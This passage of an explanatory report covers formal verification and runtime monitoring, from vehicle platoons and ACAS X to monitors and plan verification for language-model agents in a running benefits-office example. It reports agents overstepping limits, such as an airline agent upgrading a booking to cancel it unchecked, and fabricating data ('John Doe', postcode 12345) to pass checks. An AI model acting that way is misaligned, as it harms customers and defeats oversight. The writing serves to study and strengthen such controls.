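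The weakest point is the simplified agent, A′, because the third line is useful only if A′ sends and receives the same messages as the real code. Kamali and colleagues extracted formulas from the timed model and checked them on the code, which is good evidence of a match but weaker than generating the model automatically. Their timings for joining show why this matters. They report that joining always takes 50 to 90 seconds, but the steps they list add up to 30 to 70 seconds: 5 to 15 for opening the gap, 15 to 25 for changing lanes, 5 to 15 for approaching and 5 to 15 for closing the gap. Either the model contains delays that the paper doesn't list, or one of the numbers is wrong.

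The results also depend on assumptions about everything outside the agents. The properties of the agent program concern what the agent believes. So if a faulty sensor reports that the vehicle has changed lanes when it hasn't, the agent may switch on automatic speed control in the wrong lane without violating those properties.

The verified code has no procedure for radio delays. The researchers wanted the platoon to keep a safe distance during short delays and to dissolve after long ones, but when they added these procedures, AJPF could no longer verify anything. The omission is serious because a vehicle travelling at 90 km/h covers the normal five-metre gap in a fifth of a second.

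Other drivers don't appear in the models, so the results don't cover a car that cuts into the 17-metre gap. The models do allow the joining driver to change lanes too slowly. In that case, the leader has the gap closed again, and if the vehicle is already halfway into it, the control programs must avoid a collision. Kamali and colleagues leave these programs to the standard mathematics of control engineering. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) addresses that part of the problem with formal models of the controllers.

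### The safe region of a collision-avoidance system

Two aircraft can be in infinitely many positions, so a model checker can't list them all. A deductive proof instead derives the result from the equations of motion, often with software that checks each step. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used this method on ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to succeed TCAS. Like TCAS, it advises pilots to climb or descend. For each advisory, the researchers worked out the safe region, which is the set of situations in which following that advisory prevents a collision.

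A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose another aircraft flies level, and ours gets an advisory to climb at 25 feet per second or faster. Let h be our altitude minus the other aircraft's, in feet, and t the number of seconds until the two are close enough horizontally to collide. If they need 100 feet of vertical separation by then, the safe region is:

h + 25t ≥ 100

To prove this, suppose the inequality is true now. Every second, h grows by at least 25 and t falls by 1, so h + 25t can't get smaller. When t reaches zero, h is therefore at least 100, and it keeps growing while the climb continues. This argument covers every starting position in the region. A statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step is called an invariant, and finding one is often the hardest part of a deductive proof.

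If both aircraft are at the same altitude, the advisory is safe with four seconds left. If our pilot may fly level for up to five seconds before responding, the condition becomes h + 25(t − 5) ≥ 100, and the advisory has to come with at least nine seconds left.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the actual theorem. With L for "the advisory is in its safe region", and slightly different names for the parts, it is:

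(initial conditions ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acceleration; motion)*] no collision

- [program] φ: φ is true after every possible run of the program.
- advisory; ?L: the system issues a new advisory, and the theorem considers only runs on which L is true of it.
- ∪ skip: alternatively, the system keeps the current advisory.
- acceleration; motion: the aircraft accelerate within assumed limits, then move as the equations prescribe.
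- *: the whole sequence can repeat any number of times.

In words, if the aircraft start in a safe region and each new advisory is issued within its own safe region, the aircraft never collide. The researchers described the region in two ways. They proved the theorem using the implicit description, which requires the calculated positions to be far enough apart at every relevant moment. The explicit description resembles the inequality above and is easier to compare with a real system's output. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* shows that the safety proof for the explicit version follows easily from the proof for the implicit one.

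Because of the test ?L, the theorem doesn't prove that ACAS X gives only safe advice. Proving this requires comparing the system's actual advisories with the region. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues made this comparison for a version then in development and found cases where its advice conflicted with the theorem.

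Such a conflict doesn't necessarily mean the aircraft would have collided. The region contains only situations in which no further advisory is needed, so a second advisory might still have kept them apart. It may also have been too late for any advisory to be safe. In the simplified example, with the aircraft at the same altitude and three seconds left, a climb leaves them 25 feet short, but a descent at the same rate would do no better. The most worrying cases are those where a different advisory would have been safe, and engineers can use the region to find them.

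The theorem also assumes that pilots respond in time and follow the advice, which did not happen at Überlingen. The model restricts what the other aircraft can do, which *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions.

### A protocol for merging maps

The protocol that agents use to reach agreement also needs checking. In the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest, teams of agents assembled block structures on a grid, and each agent could see only its immediate surroundings. Each agent made its own map, with its starting position as (0, 0), and agents merged their maps when they met. Luckcuck and Cardoso (2021) analysed the winning team's protocol in *Formal Verification of a Map Merging Protocol in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest*. The team had won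 despite many failures, most of them still unexplained.

Each map has a leader, and at first every agent leads its own. When agent 1 identifies agent 2, it asks its leader to merge the two maps. Both agents may start a merge at the same time, so a request goes ahead only if the requesting leader has the lower number. The other leader must also confirm that it still leads its map. If agent 2 asks to merge with agent 3, but agent 1 absorbs agent 3's map first, agent 3 cancels agent 2's request. Otherwise, agent 2 would merge with a map that agent 3 no longer controls, much as the payment agent in the benefits office paid from an outdated copy.

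Luckcuck and Cardoso translated the protocol by hand into a formal language for communicating processes, which took one person about a year of part-time work. They confirmed that the model could reproduce six scenarios based on real matches, then used a model checker to examine all of its nearly 1.6 million states. The model never entered an endless loop of internal steps, and it could reach a state in which one leader had everyone's map. Each check took less than nine seconds.

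They conclude that all the maps eventually merge, but the last check seems to show less. By their definition, it establishes that the model can finish. In temporal logic, this is closer to E F merged than to A F merged, and a model that sometimes deadlocked before finishing could also pass.

The model also has only three agents, so it can't represent a merge that involves four, which happens when the two agents that meet each have a separate leader. With a fourth agent, each scenario took over a minute and a half instead of a second, and the exhaustive checks used up the computer's eight gigabytes of memory.

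A deductive argument can cover teams of any size. Each completed merge reduces the number of leaders by one, so a team of n agents can complete at most n − 1 merges. Agent 1 never loses its map, because no agent has priority over it. These facts don't guarantee that the merges happen, which also requires the agents to keep meeting and replying. Luckcuck and Cardoso assume that every agent eventually replies. Their model also omits the maps' contents, so it can't reveal a mistake in converting one agent's coordinates to another's.

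### How AI has changed the cost of proof

For decades, the main objection to proving software correct was the cost. The classic example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of code per person-year.

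Language models can now write many of these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this is one of the best uses for them, because a model's mistakes do little harm. A separate program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. The checker can have bugs too, but its core is small. Programmers have written the core of Lean, a widely used checker, in several languages so that they can compare the results (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

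Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar task previously took three specialists five months.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest effort so far. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash. It turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs for 239 of them, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the results. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs it had found.

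According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof concerns whether the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that one of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. An ordinary fuzz test would be very unlikely to find it.

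The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the test programs use, in the way they use them. The programs run a single thread, include all their code in one file, and run on a RISC-V processor in a mathematical model of Linux. Most office servers have a different type of processor, so they run different machine code from the code in the proofs. The seL4 proof established that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a library can satisfy a no-crash property and still return the wrong answer every time. The 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote therefore do not provide 900 times as much assurance as seL4's 200,000.

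The specification matters more when proofs become easier to produce. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code of older software that contained 21 known logic bugs, which break a program's intended rules, often without causing a crash. In one method, the model attempted an informal proof that the code was correct. It found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Newer models had memorized many of the older bugs during training, so both scores may be somewhat high, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The model is evidently better at reading code than at working out what its programmers intended.

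A model can also write the specification, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, warn in Inc. Russia that this can create a false sense of security. If a model misunderstands a rule and then writes the specification, the program and the proof, all three may be consistent with each other but wrong.

Software beneath the verified code can also fail. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a night of automated attacks on a compression library verified in Lean. More than 105 million test runs exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the library needs to run. The library's proofs did not cover the runtime. An office that uses verified components should therefore keep testing the complete system.

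### Why proved code doesn't make a language model right

Suppose the benefits office runs its eligibility agent on a language model and proves that the surrounding code enforces the payment rule. The theorem would have this form:

For every reply r that the model could give, the office's run with reply r satisfies the payment rule.

The theorem covers every reply, so it holds however badly the model behaves. It also still holds after the office switches to a new model, whereas tests would have to be repeated. But for the same reason, it can't be used to predict which reply the model will give. If the model wrongly counts a student grant as income and refuses the claim, the code meets its specification by paying nothing. Surrounding code can block actions that are always forbidden, but it can't choose correctly between approval and refusal when the specification permits both. Costantini also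 notes that proof before deployment is not enough for systems that new agents can join. In the office, a new agent might be able to pay claims without going through the verified code.

Other proofs about language models have the same limitation. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and its collaborators released in 2026, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text, takes about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Such a proof could show claimants that the office used the model it had tested rather than a cheaper one, but not that the model's decision was lawful.

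To prove that the decisions themselves are right, the office would need a formula for the right decision. It can write one for much of benefits law, such as income limits and the treatment of grants. But it can then also put these rules into an ordinary program and verify the program, so the language model no longer has to apply them. Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

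The model could still read the claimants' letters and payslips and turn them into facts for the program. The work is then divided as in the platoon, with the language model in place of the sensors. If the model mistakes a student grant for wages, the verified program will correctly apply the law to incorrect information. But a wrong fact is much easier to find than a wrong judgement in a model's reasoning. Before refusing a claim, the office can show the claimant the few facts the program used and ask whether they are right.

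## Checking language-model agents before and while they act

Offices will often want a language model to do more than read letters and pass facts to a verified program. If a claimant writes that she has moved house, lost her job and changed banks, an agent could work out which records to read, which to update and in what order, even if no programmer had foreseen that combination.

The earlier proof methods don't transfer directly to language-model agents. Kamali and colleagues could check their platoon agent because its plans were written in its code. A language model's weights contain no readable plans, and its choices are partly random. The agent also plans during the task, often in response to the last tool's output, so there is no complete plan to verify before it starts.

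Engineers can still check the workflow around the model before deployment, and check each action the model proposes during a task. They can also require the model to write a plan before it acts, and check the plan.

### Checking the workflow before deployment

Developers often build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph, which represent the agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a tool, a branching point or a human approval, and arrows lead to the possible next steps. The language model can influence which arrow the program follows but can't add one. The graph is therefore a finite model of the system, and because the framework runs this same graph, nobody has to write a separate model by hand.

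Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a tool that reads the graph from four such frameworks and checks that:

- the workflow can reach every exit from the start;
- it can still reach an exit from every step it might get to;
- no step except an exit is a dead end;
- every arrow out of a branching point has a condition;
- the graph contains a human approval step or, in a stricter version, has one on every path to a sensitive tool;
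- every tool step names its tools.

One of their examples is an agent that sorts emails into urgent and normal, drafts replies and sends them. The developer forgot to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step. The tool reports the path that ends at the drafting step, much as a model checker returns a counterexample. A runtime monitor might never detect this fault, because failing to send a reply breaks no rule about what the agent may do.

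The tool also checks rules about order, such as "a person reviews every drafted email". It turns each rule into a small state machine and follows every path through the graph, updating the machine as it goes. This is quick because the graphs are small. Even with 5,000 nodes, the six basic checks took about a tenth of a second.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 steps each. Five had a structural defect, and ten failed a policy requiring human approval. These figures don't show how common such faults are, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes. Some of the ten did low-risk work that arguably needs no approval.

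The results depend on whether the tool reads the graph correctly. In LangGraph, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would treat a step called "caseworker review" as an ordinary model call. The results also depend on whether the rules are written correctly. One of Xavier and colleagues' 15 example rules is called "Deploy approval", but its formula requires approval after the deployment, so an agent that released software first and asked for approval afterwards would satisfy it.

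A bigger limitation is that the graph may omit most of what needs checking. If a developer gives the model ten tools and lets it call them in a loop until it marks the task as done, almost any sequence of calls is a path through the graph. The benefits office could avoid this by making approval and payment separate steps. The graph would still contain no claim numbers, so checking it could show that an approval comes before every payment, but not that both concern the same claim.

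### A monitor for the payment rule

A runtime monitor can compare claim numbers because it receives the actual calls. For the rule that the office never pays a claim without a positive decision on that same claim, the monitor can keep one small state machine per claim:

| Current state | Approval arrives | Rejection or reversal arrives | Agent asks to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved (start) | Change to "approved" | No change | Block the payment |
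| Approved | No change | Change to "not approved" | Allow the payment |

The woman in this example has a heating claim, number 31, and a housing claim, number 32. In a good run, the eligibility agent approves claim 31, which changes the machine for that claim to "approved". The payment agent then asks to pay claim 31, and the monitor allows the payment because the claim's machine is in the "approved" state.

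In a bad run, the payment agent goes by the name on the approval and picks the wrong claim:

| Event | State of claim 31 | State of claim 32 | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not approved | Not approved | – |
| Eligibility agent approves claim 31 | Approved | Not approved | None needed |
| Payment agent asks to pay claim 32 | Approved | Not approved | Blocks the payment |

The same machine would stop the payment agent from paying based on an outdated copy after a reversal, but not from paying claim 31 twice, because the rule doesn't cover repeated payments. Adding a third state, "paid", in which the monitor blocks further payments, would prevent this.

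*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a system that compiles temporal formulas into state machines, so engineers don't have to draw them by hand. The state machines can block an agent's tool calls as they happen or evaluate recorded runs afterwards.

The monitor works the same way with any language model, but its guarantee holds only under three conditions. Every payment must go through the monitor. The monitor must get approvals from the office's records, because a language model can write that a claim is approved when it isn't. The office must also lock the record between the check and the payment, as with the seven-state model.

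### Rules, constrained generation and early warnings

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write monitoring rules, each with a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response. One example rule is triggered before any bank transfer. If the recipient is outside the user's family, the user must confirm the transfer. Rules can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the model reconsider.

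The researchers tested the rules on an agent that received 750 risky programming instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the rest, 58 were in two categories where the agent had ignored the instruction and written harmless code. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged about one in six harmless, and let those run.

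In simulated household tasks, the agent without the rules carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, which seems a reasonable trade-off. However, people had written the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for household hazards from a few examples, those rules caught only 71% of the hazards.

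Constrained generation intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing its call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that translates rules into logical formulas. It uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, to check whether the agent's next call is compatible with the rules and the agent's earlier actions. If it isn't, the system backtracks and has the model write something else. Agents complied with the rules in 82.3% of cases under AgentSpec and in 100% under Agent-C. The 100% follows from the design and doesn't show whether the formulas express the right rules.

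These methods intervene only when a call would immediately break a rule, which is sometimes too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot is carrying groceries at the far end of the garden after nine and a half minutes, it cannot get back in time, and blocking any single action will not prevent the violation.

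ProbGuard therefore estimates the risk in advance. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one situation led to another in past runs. From these frequencies it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. Suppose that when an address is missing, the intake agent guesses one in 10% of past runs, and that 60% of those guesses lead to a payment to the wrong person. The probability of staying safe is then:

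1 − (0.10 × 0.60) = 0.94

If the office has set a threshold of 0.95, the system intervenes as soon as it notices the missing address.

In household tasks, adding a warning to the model's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent, rather than warning it, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with the warning. The researchers also applied the method to a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, it gave warnings as early as 15.8 seconds before a violation, but in one scenario only a hundredth of a second before.

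Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun prove that the estimated probability is close to the true one if the system has learned from enough runs. The driving models learned from only 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than the guarantee requires. The frequencies were also measured on one version of the agent, so a new language model would probably need new runs.

### Why blocking cannot finish a task

A monitor can prevent any action it controls from violating a safety property. But if a claim stays undecided, there is no forbidden action to block. With a thirty-day deadline, the monitor could report the delay but could not prevent it, because the delay happens when time passes and nobody acts.

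The office could, for example, have the monitor pass every claim still open on day 25 to a caseworker, but a decision would then depend on the caseworker. Blocking an agent's call can add to the delay, since the agent may retry the call or give up.

The number of blocked actions is therefore a poor measure of how well a monitored agent works, and so is the number of completed tasks. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at a simulated airline desk in which a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already taken place. The agent got full marks on the benchmark because both reservations ended up cancelled.

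The safe success rate counts only tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule on the way. For n tasks:

safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

Here successᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 otherwise, and violationᵢ is 1 if it breaks any rule during the task. If the office reaches the right result on 80 of 100 claims but breaks a rule on 15 of those 80, its safe success rate is 65%. An agent scores zero if it refuses every task or breaks a rule on every task.

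### The verifier tax

By this measure, monitoring did little good in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026), which tested two small open-weight models on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model worked either alone or with a planner and a verifier, which reviewed every proposed action and could send it back for revision. One version of the verifier had the company's rules in its instructions and another did not. With three runs of each task, there were 2,970 episodes in total.

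The verifiers stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, tasks and design. The table compares the model alone with the version whose verifier had the rules:

| Model and tasks | Completed, model alone | Completed safely, model alone | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
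| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and rose slightly with one, so the table doesn't show that blocking unsafe actions ruins an agent's ability to finish. The "tax" in the title is mainly extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, some of which went to planning rather than checking.

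The verifier was also much weaker than the state machine for the payment rule. It was the same language model as the agent with different instructions, so the two probably missed many of the same errors. After three consecutive rejections, the system let the agent's last proposal through. This happened in only 28 episodes, so it explains little of the result, but a monitor with this exception can't guarantee anything about the agent's actions.

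Most of the retail violations by GPT-OSS-20B came from invented data. In one episode, a customer didn't want to share her details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task without identifying the customer. So many invented details got through that the 94% figure probably excludes them from the actions the verifier should have stopped. Sah and colleagues suggest having an ordinary program check whether each identifier came from an earlier lookup. The benefits office could do the same with claim numbers and bank accounts.

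As Dantas and colleagues point out, the finding comes from this single study. Larger models do much better. In He and colleagues' tests on a newer version of the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52% of them safely without a monitor. The two studies define violations differently, so the comparison is rough, but the near-zero rates are unlikely to hold for current models.

### Verifying a plan before acting

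If an agent's action is blocked halfway through a task, the agent may already have done something it can't undo. Soteria, which He and colleagues published in November 2026, therefore makes the agent write a plan and verifies it before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a graph of steps with conditional branches for different possible results of each call, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance what the tools will return.

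A program verifier called Dafny then makes three checks, which are easiest to explain using the benefits office:

- *Tool contracts.* Every call must meet the tool's conditions. If the payment tool accepts only positive amounts, the plan must ensure that the amount is positive whenever it reaches that call.
- *Progress.* The plan must not get stuck. If it approves claimants whose income is below the limit and refuses those whose income is above it, it has no next step for somebody exactly at the limit, and the verifier rejects it.
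- *Policy.* Every path through the plan must obey the office's rules.

The policy rules are formulas about sequences of calls. In this notation, the payment rule would be:

∀p: pay. ∃d: decide. d ≺ p ∧ d.claim = p.claim ∧ d.result = approved

The formula requires that every call p that pays a claim has an earlier call d that approved the same claim. It still allows a payment after an approval is reversed, so the office would need another formula to forbid that. Soteria can also require that a value, such as a refund amount, comes from an earlier lookup, which addresses the problem of invented data.

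If a plan fails a check, the planner receives a description of the fault and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. Long plans are harder to get right, so the planner can reuse verified plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation. In one comparison, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a fully verified plan with reuse, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

The agent can still depart from a verified plan, and sometimes no plan passes every check, so a monitor also examines each call during the task and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent can look at the plan's remaining steps and choose another way forward. The plan also helps with duties the agent must fulfil later. A monitor can stop an agent from writing to a file it hasn't read, but it can't make the agent reread the file afterwards to check the result. Soteria can reject a plan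 that omits this rereading, and it checks for unfulfilled duties when the task ends.

He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With Soteria, the agents never violated the stated rules. With the alternatives, which included AgentSpec and a language model acting as a judge, at most 93% of tasks were free of violations. The share of tasks completed safely was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher with Soteria than with the best alternative, depending on the model and the tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, showing the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed safely.

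| Tasks | No monitor | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% / 52.0% | 62.0% / 56.0% | 88.0% / 88.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% / 46.5% | 44.7% / 37.7% | 90.4% / 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal (43 tasks) | 30.2% / 11.6% | 27.9% / 9.3% | 18.6% / 18.6% |

This is good evidence that blocking doesn't have to make an agent useless. The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, safe success was 44% with an unverified plan, 46% after adding verification, 50% with reusable plans and 60% with the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the monitor raised safe success from 38% to 62%. The monitor produced the largest gain, at least when the agent had a plan to fall back on.

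Part of the improvement has little to do with safety. On retail tasks without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. Soteria's plan specified which change to make.

The monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so the absence of violations is less impressive than it sounds. A language model drafted most of these rules from the companies' policies, and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to improve a specification, but it means that the rules and the test were not independent. Any remaining errors in the rules, including mistakes in translating the policies, would not appear in the results.

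The gain in success is also less certain than it appears in the main table, because it comes from one attempt per task. The researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria then completed 50.8% of the tasks safely and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

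The progress check doesn't guarantee that a task will succeed. A plan can end in a step that declines the request, so a plan that declined every request could probably pass all three checks. Plans also can't return to an earlier step, which rules out instructions such as "keep asking until the claimant replies". Verification relies on an accurate description of each tool. If a tool returns something its description excludes, Soteria stops the task.

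Replanning at every turn of a conversation is expensive. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost an average of 80 cents under Soteria and 32 cents without a monitor. On the file and terminal tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria was cheaper, at 43 cents compared with 97. An office could reasonably pay for Soteria for refusals and payments and use a simple monitor for routine enquiries.

### Monitoring a team as a whole

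Giving each agent its own monitor can miss harm caused by a combination of permitted actions. Suppose the intake agent may update a claimant's bank details on request, and the payment agent may pay an approved claim into whatever account is on file. The day before a payment, a fraudster who has the claimant's personal data asks the intake agent to change the account number. Each agent does only what its rules allow, so neither monitor blocks anything, and the money goes to the fraudster.

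The office needs a rule that covers account changes and payments together, such as "no payment within seven days of a change of account, unless a caseworker has confirmed the change with the claimant". To enforce this rule, a monitor must receive the intake agent's updates, the payment agent's calls and a record of the caseworker's confirmation.

Recorded runs often lack that kind of information. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked recorded runs of agents against temporal-logic rules that required earlier approval for actions such as payments and deletions. The runs included attacks made up of calls that each looked ordinary. The rules flagged about 70% of the successful attacks in one collection, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings rarely showed whether anyone had approved an action, so the monitor mostly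 flagged every action of a risky type, and a better logic would not have fixed this. The benefits office should therefore decide what to log before choosing which rules to monitor, and should log the claim, the approver and the time for each approval.

Errors can also arise when one agent hands work to another. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that redesigns a battery cooling plate. A design agent changes the shape, a simulation agent calculates temperatures and pressures, a verification agent assesses the evidence, and another agent requests approval for the official design. If the simulation agent runs before updating its model to the new shape, every tool reports success, but the results describe the old plate. Two reports may also seem to confirm each other when both rely on the same faulty model.

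To fix this, they propose that every handover identify the exact version of the work and what changed. The receiving agent checks this itself instead of relying on a message that the previous step is complete. This would also suit the benefits office, where the payment agent could check the version of the decision as well as the claim number. The evidence for teams is thin, though, because the researchers tested handovers only with fixed inputs and no working team of agents. In other tests of the framework, none of 29 hazardous changes got through, which they describe as conformance to a closed set of cases rather than a safety probability. Even if those cases had been a random sample, the 3/n limit would be about 10%.

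Other researchers have started to write assume-guarantee contracts for language-model agents, which state what an agent guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* checks such contracts at the boundary between one agent and its tools, and presents this as a first step towards combining the contracts of several agents. *Agent Contracts* (2026) treats limits on an agent's resources as prohibitions and the required quality of its work as an obligation, and stops an agent that violates its contract. This limits resource use, but stopping the payment agent because it has used up its resources would leave claimants waiting.

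*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that checks on single events can't express requirements about a whole run. It combines several kinds of requirement at one point of control and leaves monitoring across a group of agents to companion work. So designs for monitoring whole teams exist, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

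A monitor for several agents also has to put their actions in the right order. If the intake agent's message about a new bank account arrives two seconds late, the monitor may allow a payment it should have blocked. The simplest solution is for both agents to write to one database, which assigns the order and rejects any payment that breaks the rule. Payments then stop whenever the database is down. This is probably acceptable for payments, since a late payment is usually easier to put right than one sent to a fraudster.

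Some teams fail without taking any forbidden action. The sepsis-triage teams often failed because they skipped a test, which left a monitor with no action to block. Making the required step a condition for a later action often helps. For example, the liveness property "somebody must test the complete program" can become the safety property "nobody may submit the program until somebody has run it on real records." A monitor that receives every agent's actions can enforce the safety property, although it can't make the agents fix the problems the test reveals.

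## Certification: turning evidence into permission to operate

Even with a proof, a clean test record and a working monitor, the benefits office still needs permission to use its agents. Somebody with the authority to refuse has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for this particular use.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish between regulations, standards and certification. A regulation is a rule, policy or law that a recognised authority issues to make systems safe. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to show compliance. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies. For an aircraft, legislators and the aviation authority make the regulations, expert committees write the standards, and the authority certifies the design. Fisher and colleagues call certification a legal assessment rather than a scientific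 one. The certifier must eventually decide yes or no, even if the evidence supports only a probability.

### An assurance case for the benefits office

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A proof of the payment rule and thousands of test results are not an assurance case until someone explains why they are enough or what is missing. Pan and colleagues describe a similar document, the reliability case. They require it to define failure, state the operating conditions, present the evidence and list the events that require renewing that evidence.

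The office's top claim should be narrow, for example that this version of the three agents may decide and pay heating and housing claims for one year, from people with an address in the district, provided that a caseworker confirms every refusal. The table divides this top claim into sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The specification matches the law | The ministry and claimants' organisations judge example runs | The reviewers thought of the unusual cases |
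| The office never pays a claim without a positive decision on that claim | Model checking of the workflow, a proof about the payment code, a runtime monitor | Every payment goes through the monitor |
| Fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, both overall and for students with grants | 3,000 random claims without an error, and another 3,000 from students with grants | Future claims resemble the test claims |
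| The office decides every complete claim within thirty days | Load tests, and a rule that passes open claims to a caseworker on day 25 | Enough caseworkers are at work |
| Claimants can get a wrong refusal corrected | A trial with real claimants, and appeal records | People who get a wrong refusal will appeal |

All the sub-claims are about the whole office. A separate case for each of the three agents could not replace this one, because agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

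The assumption that future claims will resemble the test claims is probably the most likely to fail, because rents, forms and benefit rules change every year. The office can watch for this by having caseworkers recheck 250 random decisions a month. If the student-grant mistake came back and made 0.5% of decisions wrong, the sample would have a 71% chance of including at least one of them in the first month and a 92% chance within two months. The case should also commit the office to a response, such as sending all claims with grants to caseworkers until someone finds the cause.

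A certifier is most useful when challenging the entries in the right-hand column. For the payment rule, the certifier would look for a way to pay a claim without going through the monitor, perhaps using a manual payment screen that the office installed years before the agents and forgot about.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Certifiers often assume that engineers can list every hazard in advance and that the list won't change during the system's life. Fisher and colleagues think this assumption fails for autonomous systems in complicated surroundings. They therefore divide such a system into a layer for fast physical reactions, a layer that follows written rules, and a layer of general principles for situations where no rule fits or where following the rule would do harm. One of their seven domain studies is about unmanned aircraft:

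| Layer | In an unmanned aircraft | What the manufacturer must show | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and on course | It flies as competently as a human pilot in a wide range of realistic conditions | Simulation, flight tests, proofs about the control equations |
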